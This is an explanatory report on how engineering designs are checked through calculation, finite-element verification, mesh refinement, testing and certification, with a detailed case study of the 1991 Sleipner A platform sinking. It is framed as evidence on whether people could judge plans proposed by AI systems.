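# How engineering designs are checked by simulation, testing and certification, and whether AI-generated plans could be checked the same way

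## Why checking an engineering design is a middle case

An engineering design describes something that does not yet exist, such as a bridge, an aircraft or a computer chip, in enough detail for other people to build it. Checking a design means judging, before anyone depends on the object, whether it will do what its users want. Engineers calculate how the object should behave, compare their calculations with measurements, leave a margin for error, and test real specimens by loading or running them. Other engineers review the work. For aircraft and many other things that could kill people, a public authority must also approve the design before it goes into use. Most designs that pass turn out well enough, but some have failed badly, and engineers have rewritten their procedures after many of these failures.

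### A proof, a bridge and a school reform

Proposals differ greatly in how fully anyone can judge them in advance. A mathematical proof written for a computer is near the most checkable end of the range. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can test each step against the rules of logic. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the hypothesis as written in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, is the one mathematicians mean, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accept the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for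 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules were accepted by Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every step.

A person checking such a proof needs to know what the theorem says, but needs no facts about the physical world. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement as typed is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released in October 2026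 also does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies.

The software can also be wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. The remedy was to run several checkers written by different people, and to write checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness. So even a "complete" check of a proof depends on people agreeing on the statement and trusting the tools, though it still provides far more certainty than anyone can have about a bridge.

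A checker needs facts as well as logic to judge a bridge design, including how heavy the lorries will be, how hard the wind blows, what lies under the foundations, how strong the steel is and how well the welders work. Nobody can prove that a list of such facts is complete, so nobody can prove that the bridge will stand. But engineers can measure most of the items one at a time, and the results apply to other bridges. If a sample of steel breaks under a certain pulling force in a laboratory, other steel of the same grade will break under nearly the same force.

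A plan to reform a country's schools lacks much of that. Trials in India and western Kenya had found that pupils learn more when schools hire extra teachers on short-term contracts. In *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested whether this result depended on who ran the programme. They randomly split 192 Kenyan primary schools into three groups of 64. Schools in the first group got no contract teacher, those in the second got one through the charity World Vision, and those in the third got one through the Ministry of Education. According to Development Impact, a World Bank blog, both programmes used the same recruitment procedures and salaries. Test scores rose in the charity's programme but did not change in the government's.

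The causes were probably things that no reader of the written plan would have seen. *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning in Kenya*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, begins with the teachers' union, which demanded permanent posts for all contract teachers. Teachers hired by the government were less inclined than the charity's to believe that their contracts depended on performance. Their pay was also three months late rather than two, and they were in class 63% of the time rather than 73%. These causes are less certain than the result, since the researchers assigned the management at random but not the union's reaction or the late pay. The trial did work as a check, but it did so by putting the plan into effect in real schools for over a year, and anyone who had used the charity's good results to forecast the ministry's would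 have been misled.

The middle case matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems may come to propose plans that people could not have found, and safety may then depend on whether people can judge those plans. People could judge the Riemann proof because logic supplies a nearly complete check, but most plans that act on the world have no comparable check. Researchers still dispute whether checking is generally easier than producing. Engineering is the best-documented practice of judging proposals by their physical consequences, so its record is evidence of how far such judging can go.

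### Load, stress and strength in a shelf bracket

A shelf bracket is enough to explain the basic terms. Suppose it has a flat steel arm, 25 mm wide and 8 mm thick, that sticks out 200 mm from a back plate screwed to the wall.

The *load* is the force that acts on the bracket from outside. If at worst 20 kg of books press on the very tip of the arm, the load is about 200 newtons. *Stress* is the force inside the material per unit of area, and it is highest where the arm meets the plate. For a flat arm like this one, engineers multiply the load by the length and divide by a number that depends on the cross-section, the width times the thickness squared over six:

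- load × length = 200 × 200 = 40,000 newton-millimetres
- width × thickness² ÷ 6 = 25 × 64 ÷ 6 ≈ 267 cubic millimetres
- stress = 40,000 ÷ 267 ≈ 150 newtons per square millimetre

A material's *strength* is the stress it can bear before it fails. Ordinary mild steel starts to bend permanently at about 250 newtons per square millimetre, so the arm will hold.

The shelf may still fall, because permanent bending of the arm is only one *failure mode*, or particular way in which a design can fail. The same 40,000 newton-millimetres also levers the plate away from the wall. If the top screw sits 80 mm above the plate's lower edge and resists all of that effect, the pull on it is 40,000 ÷ 80 = 500 newtons. A good plug in brick can resist that, but a plug in crumbling plaster might fail at 300 newtons, and the shelf would then come down under just 12 kg of books with the steel undamaged. The calculation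 for the arm was correct, but it did not cover the screw. Other failure modes take time to develop. A crack can grow under a load that comes and goes (fatigue), or rust can thin the arm in a damp room. The US aviation rules in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* require manufacturers to report significant defects or failures in an aircraft's primary structure that result from "fatigue, understrength, corrosion" and similar causes.

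The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions for which engineers have approved a design. For the bracket, it might be a load of up to 200 newtons, no more than 200 mm from the wall, on sound brick in a dry room. If someone screws the bracket to a plaster wall, it is outside the envelope and the earlier checks no longer apply. An aircraft's flight manual must state its operating limitations for the same reason. NASA tells its engineers not to rely on a reused product's good record in its original application, and to check it again for the new system.

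### Why the requirement comes first

The tip of the arm sinks by about 2.5 mm under its 200-newton load. That is harmless if the shelf holds books, but it may be a failure if the shelf holds a laboratory balance that must stay level, even though nothing has broken. No calculation can settle whether the sag is acceptable. Somebody has to say what the shelf is for, in terms specific enough that a measurement could show whether the shelf falls short.

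A checklist in NASA's systems engineering handbook lists "safe", "adequate", "robust", "sufficient" and "lightweight" as unverifiable terms that requirements should not contain. A usable requirement has the form "The structure shall withstand loads of…", with a number and a tolerance, and its writer must be able to say how to measure whether the product meets it. For example, "a strong bracket" would have to become "The bracket shall carry 200 newtons at the tip without permanent bending, and the tip shall sink by no more than 3 mm".

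A precise requirement can still be the wrong one, as the typed version of Fermat's theorem was, or leave something out. The same checklist includes a question about missing requirements and lists areas that people overlook, such as transport, storage and training, but it cannot guarantee that nothing else is missing. The bracket's requirement, as worded above, does not mention rust, so a bracket that rusts through in two years could still meet it on the day of the test.

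### Verification, validation and certification

*Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), distinguishes two checks on a computer model. *Verification* means showing that the model solves its equations correctly. *Validation* means showing, by comparison with measurements, that those equations describe the real object well enough for the intended use.

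Suppose a program predicts that the bracket's tip will sink by 2.5 mm, and a hand calculation from the same equations gives the same figure. That agreement is a small piece of verification. Then someone hangs 20 kg on a real bracket and measures 4 mm. The program solved its equations correctly, but those equations are for a perfectly rigid wall and back plate, and the real ones give a little. Only the measurement could have revealed this, because the hand calculation made the same assumption.

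*Certification* is an authority's formal finding that a design meets a stated set of requirements. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issue of type certificate* requires the manufacturer of a new type of aircraft to submit the design with the test reports and computations that show compliance. If the evidence satisfies the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency issues a type certificate, which signifies that the design complies with the applicable standards, according to the FAA's *How it Works*. The finding covers only the design's compliance with those standards. It does not permit anyone to fly a particular aircraft, which requires a separate airworthiness certificate, according to the textbook *Airworthiness*.

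Engineers in different fields use "verification" and "validation" differently. In NASA's handbook, verification means confirming that a finished product meets its specified requirements, whether by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. The question for verification is "Was the end product realized right?", and for validation it is "Was the right end product realized?" Hanging 20 kg on the bracket to see whether it meets its specification is therefore verification in NASA's sense, but under ASME's definitions the same measurement would be used to validate a model. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses a third definition, in which verification covers a model's compliance with all its requirements and specifications, not only its equations. Roy (2013), in *Fundamental concepts and terminology*, found that usage was converging within some communities but still differed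 significantly overall. To avoid confusion, this report uses "checking" for every way of judging whether a design or plan will do what people want, and "verification" only in ASME's narrow sense.

### The usual order of the checks

A design normally goes through its checks in roughly the following order, though reviewers often start early and a failed test returns the design to the calculation stage.

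| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, by hand or computer | Parts too weak for the loads the designers thought of | Loads and failure modes that nobody put into the calculation |
| Comparison with measurement | Equations that leave out something important | Behaviour outside the range of the measurements |
| Safety margin | Finds no errors, but absorbs small ones and ordinary variation in load and strength | Large errors, and failure modes to which nobody applied a margin |
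| Physical test | Failures that nobody predicted, if the test provokes them | Slow damage, rare combinations of conditions, differences between copies |
| Independent review | Assumptions that the designers no longer notice | Mistakes that the reviewers share, and facts missing from the documents |
| Certification | Gaps in the evidence, and departures from the written requirements | Dangers that the requirements do not mention |
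| Service record | Slow, rare and unforeseen failures | Anything that has not happened yet; it also comes too late for the first users |

Cost explains much of the order. Calculation needs no hardware, and NASA's handbook says engineers generally use analysis when no prototype or finished product is available. It calls testing the most resource-intensive of the four methods. An early mistake can still be very expensive if no later check catches it in time. The concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in 1991 after its designers' computer model had underestimated the forces in part of the structure.

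The checks also differ in what they examine. Most examine the design, and engineers don't need to repeat them unless the design changes. In one part of this work, which NASA calls qualification, engineers test the design at the extremes of the environment it must withstand, to check that it works there with the expected margin. Acceptance is a smaller set of checks that engineers repeat on every unit, because a unit built to a sound design can still have a bad weld.

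The same wrong assumption can affect several of the seven checks, so they are not independent chances of finding a mistake. Suppose the bracket's designer assumes a brick wall. The calculation for the screws then uses the strength of a plug in brick, the workshop mounts its test bracket on brick, and the reviewer reads a drawing that shows brick. The bracket passes all three checks, and the results are correct for brick, but the customer's wall is made of something else. A visit to the customer's house would add far more than a second reviewer with the same drawing, because it is the only check on the list that does not start from the designer's assumption.

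## Checking the calculation: finite elements, mesh refinement and hand estimates

The formula for the bracket's arm works because the arm is a straight bar with the same cross-section from end to end. Most real parts have holes, ribs and curves, and no such formula fits them, so engineers use the *finite-element method* instead. A computer divides the object into many small pieces, each simple enough for a formula, and solves for the forces and movements of all the pieces together.

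### The method, worked on a steel strap

The steps are simple enough to do by hand for a tapering strap 200 mm long and 8 mm thick. The strap hangs from a rigid support, and a force of 10,000 newtons pulls its lower end down. Its width decreases steadily from 25 mm at the top to 12.5 mm at the bottom, so its cross-sectional area falls from 200 to 100 square millimetres.

1. *Divide the object.* The analyst cuts the strap into two *elements*, each 100 mm long, and treats each as a bar of constant cross-section: 175 square millimetres for the upper one and 125 for the lower. The points where elements meet or end are *nodes*. The strap has three, at the top, middle and bottom.
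2. *Relate force to movement in each element.* A bar stretches like a spring, with a stiffness of E × area ÷ length. E is a property of the material, about 200,000 newtons per square millimetre for steel. The upper element therefore needs 350,000 newtons per millimetre of stretch, and the lower one 250,000.
3. *Assemble the equations.* Forces must balance at every node. If u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the downward movements of the top, middle and bottom, then 350,000 × (u₁ − u₀) = 250,000 × (u₂ − u₁) at the middle, and 250,000 × (u₂ − u₁) = load at the bottom.
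4. *Apply the supports and loads.* The top cannot move, so u₀ = 0. The load is 10,000.
5. *Solve.* The lower element stretches by 0.0400 mm and the upper one by 0.0286 mm, so the bottom moves down by 0.0686 mm.
6. *Recover the stresses.* Stress is E × stretch ÷ length, which gives 57 newtons per square millimetre in the upper element and 80 in the lower.

An industrial model goes through the same steps, but its nodes can move in three directions and it may have millions of equations.

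The strap is simple enough to have an exact answer as well. The true stress at the bottom is 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 newtons per square millimetre, so the two-element model is 20% too low there, although its figure for the movement is almost right. More elements help, but not equally:

| Elements | Movement of the bottom (thousandths of a mm) | Error | Stress at the bottom (N/mm²) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
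| 2 | 68.57 | 1.1% | 80.0 | 20% |
| 4 | 69.12 | 0.3% | 88.9 | 11% |
| 8 | 69.27 | 0.07% | 94.1 | 6% |
| Exact | 69.31 | | 100 | |

Each halving of the element size cuts the error in the movement to about a quarter, but the error in the stress only to a little over half. The program solves for the movements and then works out the stress from how quickly the movement changes along the strap. A chain of short straight lines can stay very close to a curve and still have the wrong slope at the curve's end. In their critique *Some Observations On The Current Status of Performing Finite Element Analyses*, Raju (NASA's technical fellow for structures), Knight and Shivakumar complain that analysts often ignore this loss of accuracy when they report how much strength a part has to spare.

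### Where errors enter

Besides mesh size, the shape of the elements can cause errors, which are worst when elements are long and thin or badly skewed. As a rough rule, the Ship Structure Committee's *Guideline for Evaluation of Finite Elements and Results* (1996) allows flat elements to be three times as long as they are wide if the analyst needs accurate stresses, and five times if only displacements matter. Skew can cause large errors. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a study from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, models a concrete wall with distorted elements similar to those the Sleipner platform's engineers used. The shear force at the critical section, calculated from the stresses in those elements, was wrong by about 62%.

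Supports are harder to model correctly than they look. Raju and colleagues often see analysts choose whichever support is convenient to enter, and a rigid wall is more convenient than one that flexes slightly, as real walls do.

Rounding error seldom matters, but it can when a very stiff part rests on a very flexible one. Both ends of the stiff part then move by nearly the same large amount, and its stretch is the small difference between the two movements. If a computer keeps seven digits, 1.000003 minus 1.000001 leaves only one significant digit. For frames, the Ship Structure Committee advises against combining members whose stiffnesses differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, a limit it describes as conservative.

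Finally, the program itself may contain a coding fault, in which case even a perfect mesh gives a wrong answer.

### The hand estimate and the balance of forces

A careful analyst makes a rough calculation by hand, preferably before running the program, so that the computer's answer cannot influence the estimate. For the strap, dividing force by area gives a stress of 50 newtons per square millimetre at the top and 100 at the bottom. Anyone with those two figures would question the model's result of 80. Hand estimates also expose gross mistakes, such as a load in the wrong units.

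A hand estimate can be useful even when it is known to be wrong, as long as the analyst knows whether it is too high or too low. In the NAFEMS study, water presses on the wall with one newton per square metre. Symmetry alone fixes the shear force at the wall's end at 2.5 newtons for each metre of depth. The bending moment there also depends on how far the supporting concrete gives way. It would be 2.083 newton-metres if the concrete were completely rigid, and any flexibility reduces it, so that figure is a safe upper limit. The finite-element model later gave about seven-eighths of that figure. NAFEMS judged the hand estimates good enough to design the wall without a finite-element model.

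The standards body ASTM wrote its *Standard Practice for Structural Finite Element Model Verification and Validation* (2023) for aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. It includes a long checklist for catching errors before a run, such as unconnected nodes, duplicate elements and wrong materials. After the run, the analyst checks that the total load is as intended and that the supports exert an equal and opposite force. In the strap, the upper element pulls on the support with 350,000 × 0.0286 ≈ 10,000 newtons, as it should.

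Raju and colleagues recommend another quick test: remove all the supports and calculate the object's vibration frequencies. A free object can move in three directions and turn about three axes without deforming, so exactly six of the frequencies should be zero. If there are more than six zeros, parts of the model probably aren't properly connected, and if there are fewer, the analyst has probably fixed part of it in place by mistake.

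These tests catch mistakes in setting up the model but are poor at catching a mesh that is too coarse. With two elements, the strap's forces balance, but the stress at the bottom is 20% too low. NAFEMS likewise found that the forces at the wall's nodes gave the correct shear force on every mesh, even the coarsest.

### Problems with known answers

Engineers look for faults in a simulation program by giving it problems whose answers they already know. This is called *code verification*. *Solution verification* estimates the numerical error in one particular calculation. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, puts code verification first, because an error estimate from a faulty program means little. The software's developer usually does most of the code verification. ASTM's standard does not cover this work, but ASTM expects the developer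 to keep evidence of it and show that evidence to the authority on request.

Exact answers exist for few realistic problems, and those few tend to be too simple to exercise the whole program. The *method of manufactured solutions* gets round the shortage by working backwards: the tester chooses an answer and then derives the problem that has it. Take a bar of constant cross-section A and length L, held at both ends. If u is the movement at distance x along the bar, and f is the load on each millimetre of it, the equation is −E × A × u″ = f, where u″ is the second derivative of u. The tester might proceed as follows:

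- Choose u = sin(πx/L), which is zero at both ends, as the supports require.
- Differentiate twice and substitute, which gives f = E × A × (π/L)² × sin(πx/L).
- Enter that load into the program, solve on several meshes, and compare the results with the sine curve.

No real bar need ever carry such a load, since the test concerns only whether the program solves its equations.

The tester looks at how fast the error shrinks as well as how small it is. For a correct program on a fine enough mesh, the error is roughly C × hᵖ, where h is the element size, C is a constant and p is the *order of accuracy*. Theory predicts p for each type of element. With p = 2, halving the element size should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, there is probably a mistake, even if the results look plausible. Roy ranks this as the strictest of the usual tests of a program, ahead of an expert's opinion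 of the output or a simple check that the error gets smaller. In one of his examples, two programs for airflow solved a manufactured problem on five meshes, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 nodes, and both showed the expected order of about 2.

Salari and Knupp's *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000) reports blind trials of the method and concludes that it can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*, by Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan, points out that the method misses mistakes whose effect shrinks at the same rate as the numerical scheme's own error. The method also needs smooth solutions and covers only the program options that the tester switches on.

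Comparing two programs is easier but gives weaker evidence. Roy warns that new programs are often built partly from older ones, so both may contain the same fault. The review of the bracket had the same weakness, because the reviewer worked from the designer's own drawing.

### A refinement study

The last check is to repeat the calculation with smaller elements. Suppose an analyst wants the highest stress in a part, where no exact answer is available, and halves the element size twice. The three results, from the coarsest mesh to the finest, are f₃ = 90.0, f₂ = 97.0 and f₁ = 98.75 newtons per square millimetre. The ratio between successive element sizes, r, is 2.

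If the error really is C × hᵖ, the gap between successive results shrinks by a factor of rᵖ each time. The gaps are 7.0 and 1.75, so the *observed order* is

p = ln[(f₂ − f₃) ÷ (f₁ − f₂)] ÷ ln r = ln(7.0 ÷ 1.75) ÷ ln 2 = 2

Further halvings would then add a quarter of 1.75, a sixteenth of it, and so on. All those additions together come to 1.75 ÷ 3, so the result for infinitely small elements should be about

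f₀ = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) ÷ (rᵖ − 1) = 98.75 + 1.75 ÷ 3 ≈ 99.3

This step is called Richardson extrapolation. According to Roy, Richardson first used it to estimate the stresses in a masonry dam, from two numerical solutions he had worked out by hand.

The extrapolated value is itself uncertain, so analysts report an error band around the finest result. The usual one is the *grid convergence index*, which is the estimated error as a fraction of f₁, multiplied by a safety factor F:

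GCI = F × |f₁ − f₂| ÷ f₁ ÷ (rᵖ − 1) = 1.25 × 0.0177 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.7%

Dividing by rᵖ − 1 matters because the same difference between two meshes can correspond to very different errors. In Roy's example, two results differ by 5%. The error in the finer one is about 0.7% if the order is 3 and the element size has halved, but about 9% if the order is 1 and the elements have shrunk only by a factor of 1.5. Setting F to 1 would give only an even chance that the true error lies inside the band. The customary values are 1.25 for three meshes and 3 for two, where the analyst has to assume the order.

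Results from real studies fit the theory less closely. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, calculates the fraction of pressure that an engine's air inlet preserves. Three successively finer meshes give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order of convergence is 1.79, where theory predicts 2, and the grid convergence index is 0.1%.

The index can make an answer look more accurate when the result from the coarsest mesh gets worse. In the stress example, if that mesh had given 69.0 instead of 90.0, the gaps would be 28 and 1.75, the observed order would rise to 4, and the index would fall to 0.15%. The answer would look five times as accurate, even though the results from the two finer meshes had not changed. Xing and Stern, in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, criticise the index for giving unreasonably small errors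 when the observed order exceeds the theoretical one. They also object that nobody had shown statistically that the band contains the true value 95% of the time.

The NPARC tutorial includes a test of whether the meshes are fine enough for the formulas to hold. The analyst divides the index for the coarser pair of meshes by rᵖ times the index for the finer pair, and the result should be near 1. But when p is calculated from the same three results, this ratio simplifies to f₁ ÷ f₂, which is 1.02 both for the stresses above and with the bad result of 69.0. Comparing p with the theoretical order is more informative, and so is adding a fourth mesh. If the order is 2, halving the element size again should give about 99.2. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, a study of metal plates for mending ribs, used five element sizes.

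### Sharp corners and smooth pictures

The calculated stress may also never settle as the mesh is refined. The bracket's arm meets its back plate at a right angle. If the analyst draws that inner corner as perfectly sharp, the equations give an infinite stress there. Engineers call such a point a *singularity*. *Residual-based a posteriori error analysis for symmetric mixed Arnold-Winther FEM* (2017) sets out the standard test case, in which movement near the corner varies as the distance from it to the power 0.5445. Stress depends on how steeply the movement changes with distance, so it varies as the distance to the power −0.4555 and grows without limit towards the corner.

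A program still reports a finite peak stress, because its elements have a finite size. Each halving of the element size multiplies that peak by about 2 to the power 0.4555, or 1.37. If the first mesh gives 100 newtons per square millimetre, the next three give roughly 137, 188 and 258. Mild steel bends permanently at about 250, so an analyst who stops at the third mesh would pass the bracket and one who continues to the fourth would reject it. Neither peak is evidence of whether the bracket is strong enough. Raju and colleagues report that analysts commonly overlook singularities and quote a margin of strength from a single mesh, which cannot reveal the problem. Three meshes would reveal it, because the differences between successive peaks grow instead of shrinking and the formula for the observed order gives −0.46.

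Szabó explains in *Why Worry About Singularities* that the error in the peak stress is infinite even when the average error over the whole part is negligible. Szabó also estimates that getting the average error down to 1% would take about ten million equations if the analyst shrank all the elements equally, but fewer than a thousand with more complex elements that get smaller towards the corner.

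A real corner always has some small radius, and the stress converges if the model includes it. Analysts often leave the radius out to save effort. That may be harmless if the corner is far from the region of interest, but the errors it causes can spread. In the NAFEMS study, the critical section ended at a sharp corner. Adding up the computed stresses across the section gave shear forces that still differed by about 20% on the finest mesh, depending on which side of the section the analyst used.

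Colour plots usually hide the signs that a mesh is too coarse. Raju and colleagues quote an analyst whose model had run without errors and produced colour plots, and who asked, "how could the analysis and results be wrong?" In the two-element strap, the stress jumps from 57 to 80 at the middle node, which is a sign that the mesh is too coarse. By default, most programs average the two values, which gives 69, and shade the strap smoothly from one end to the other. The average is close to the true value of 67 at that node, so averaging is not a mistake in itself, but it hides the jump, and the plot still shows a maximum of 80 when the true peak is 100. Raju and colleagues therefore advise analysts to switch the averaging off first and look for jumps.

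### An exact solution of the wrong equations

The bracket model with the rigid wall would pass every check in this section, although only measurement showed how far the real bracket sags. Missing physics can be much more dangerous. Suppose a steel ruler 300 mm long, 25 mm wide and 1 mm thick stands on end and is pressed down with 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg. In an ordinary finite-element calculation, the ruler shortens very slightly and the stress is 50 ÷ 25 = 2 newtons per square millimetre, less than a hundredth of what the steel can bear. Dividing force by area by hand gives the same stress, and refining the mesh does not change it. But if the ends of a real ruler can turn, it bows out sideways at about 46 newtons. This failure, called buckling, does not appear in the ordinary calculation because the program balances the forces on the ruler's original, straight shape. Finite-element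 programs can also calculate buckling, but only if the analyst thinks to request it.

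## The loss of the Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, after water pressure broke one of its inner walls. The designers' finite-element model gave only about half the true shear force at the ends of that wall, and their rule for the concrete's strength also made the wall look safer than it was. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, had completed eleven similar bases without losing one.

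### A structure that had to float

Sleipner A was a Condeep, a type of platform whose deck stands on a hollow concrete base resting on the seabed. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, describe the base as 110 m high in total and made up of a cluster of 24 cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. The cell walls enclosed 32 small triangular gaps, called *tricells*, where the cells met.

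Builders start such a base in a dry dock and finish it afloat in a fjord. To fit the deck, they let water into the cells until the base is almost submerged, float the deck over the top, and pump the water out so that the base rises and lifts the deck. During this operation the base sits about 20 m deeper than it will in service, so this is when the walls bear their greatest pressure.

On land, engineers who are unsure about a wall can make it much thicker. If the walls of a Condeep are too thick, it will not float, or it will be unstable under tow. Designers therefore accept rather low safety factors (the load a structure must be able to carry divided by the load they expect). Norwegian Contractors specified 490 mm for the curved outer walls rather than 500 mm, which suggests that the designers believed their calculations were precise.

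*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), which draws on the companies' internal reports and interviews with the engineers, describes further pressure to save weight and money. Oil prices had fallen by almost half in 1986. After signing the contract, the Norwegian state oil company Statoil announced that the deck would be heavier than planned, which used up the spare buoyancy. The tricells also became simpler. On the preceding Gullfaks platforms, they had closed tops with pipes that let the crew control the water pressure inside. Sleipner's tricells each had a 50 cm hole in the top instead, so the sea filled them at full pressure once the cells were under water.

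### The sinking

The crew was lowering the base at about 2 m an hour, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991). At 05.49, when the base was about 5 m short of its planned depth, a loud bang came from inside it, followed by two smaller ones. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, a Norwegian industrial-heritage account, reports that almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one of the shafts. The pumps could not keep up, and the base sank about 18 minutes after the first bang. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt. The cells imploded on the way down, and seismographs recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.

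Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million, including $180 million for the base. Some accounts give much lower figures because they cover only the base.

Investigators could recover nothing useful from the seabed, so they worked from drawings, calculations and witness accounts. Statoil's team considered 24 other possible causes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). The team concluded that the first break was about 32 m above the bottom, in a wall between a tricell and a drilling shaft. Because nobody had died, there was no public inquiry. The technical reports that Statoil commissioned from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, stayed confidential until the companies settled the liability case in 1997.

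### The first error: about half the true shear force

The tricell wall behaved like a beam, with water pushing on its whole length and the tricell's corners supporting it at the ends. *Shear* is the force that tends to make one slice of the wall slide past the next. It is zero at the middle and grows steadily towards the ends, where each corner carries half the load.

In the simplified model from NAFEMS, the wall spans 5 m, so the shear at each end is the pressure times 2.5 m. Under 65 m of seawater, the pressure is about 650,000 newtons per square metre. The shear at each end is therefore about 1.6 million newtons per metre of the wall's height, or roughly the weight of 165 tonnes.

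The designers' model divided the concrete structure into 23,000 elements. Oil & Gas Journal, citing Statoil's investigation, reported that the shear forces the model calculated were 47% too low at the place where the wall broke. Wackers puts the shortfall at 43% and NAFEMS at 45%.

A coarse mesh can easily lose half the shear, because elements of this kind give their most reliable stresses at their centres, while the shear is greatest at the end of the wall. In NAFEMS's coarsest mesh, one element covers half the wall. Its centre is a quarter of the way along, where the shear is exactly half the value at the end. An analyst can still get the right answer by drawing a straight line from zero at the middle of the wall, through the value at the element's centre, to the end:

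- average shear stress at the middle of the wall: 0
- at the element's centre: 2.27 newtons per square metre, for a pressure of one newton per square metre
- at the end: 2 × 2.27 ≈ 4.55
- shear force at the end: 4.55 × 0.55 m of thickness ≈ 2.5 newtons per metre of height, which is correct

*The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), a student paper that relies on earlier accounts, says that the Sleipner analysts fitted a parabola instead of a straight line. Their elements were also skewed, and NAFEMS found an error of about 48% even at the centre when it used similar elements.

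Wackers traces part of the coarseness of the mesh to a late design change. The team found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness, so it shortened them by filling in the sharp corners with concrete. This added little weight, and colleagues thought it a smart solution. But it also reduced the number of elements along the wall in the model from six to four, which nobody expected to matter. A finer mesh would have exposed the problem, but the computers of the time could not handle one for the whole platform, and nobody analysed the tricell joint separately in detail.

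### The second error: a wall that looked too strong

When a concrete wall fails in shear, a diagonal crack runs through its thickness. Compression along the wall helps hold the crack shut, so design rules allow for some extra shear strength in walls under compression. The tricell walls were under compression, but the rule the designers used allowed for far too much extra strength. The rule came from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which the American code of 1971 had influenced. According to Collins and colleagues, it predicted that the wall would hold until the water stood 120 m above it. Selby, Vecchio and Collins (1997), in *The Failure of an Offshore Platform*, called the American provisions then in force "very unconservative", meaning unsafe.

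The wall contained plenty of steel, but little of it could stop a diagonal crack where the wall failed. A grid of bars 25 mm thick ran along each face to resist bending, but a diagonal crack opens in the concrete between the two grids. *Stirrups*, thinner bars that run through the wall from face to face, hold the two sides of such a crack together. The lower part of the wall had stirrups, but they stopped just below the point of failure because the calculations showed no need for them higher up.

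A T-headed bar, about 1 m long with a steel plate on each end to anchor it, ran across the corner of the tricell. It was meant to stop the water from forcing the corner apart, as had happened on the Statfjord A platform in the 1970s. But the bar did not reach far enough into the walls on either side, and the crack ran around its end.

Investigators agree about the first error but describe the second differently. In *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, a SINTEF paper, Ivar (1997) identifies it as the arrangement of the steel, while Collins and colleagues put more weight on the design code. The two explanations are compatible, since the code's rule made stirrups seem unnecessary and the short bar could not replace them.

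### How strong the wall really was

After the accident, the Norwegian firm responsible for the design, Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, hired Collins and Vecchio, of the University of Toronto, to study the wall. They used a *nonlinear* finite-element model, which follows the concrete as it cracks and loses stiffness. The designers' model had treated the concrete as elastic, so that doubling the load simply doubled every stress. The main figures, all for the height of water above the broken part of the wall, are:

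| Height of water | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Failure predicted by the nonlinear model after the accident |
| 65 m | Actual failure, as estimated by investigators |
| 70 m | Pressure the wall had to withstand while the deck was fitted |
| 105 m | Strength needed for a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | Failure predicted by the code's rule |

The prediction of 62 m came from the model's first run. It is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been, because the researchers already knew the base had sunk. But Norwegian Contractors commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, and Draugen Industriminne reports that the tests confirmed the causes the engineers had identified.

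The Toronto team then tried 14 combinations of stirrups and bar lengths. Either extending the stirrups higher or making the T-headed bars half a metre longer would have let the wall withstand about 20 m more water. With either change, the base would probably have survived that day, but the wall would still have withstood well under 105 m of water.

Judging from the figures, either error alone could have let the wall pass, although accounts of the accident usually blame the two together. With the correct forces, the code's rule would still have predicted failure at 120 m, which is more than 105 m. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design. With a correct rule but only 53% of the shear, the designers would have expected failure at 65 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 123 m. If the two errors multiply, the designers would have expected the wall, which failed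 at 65 m, to withstand more than 200 m.

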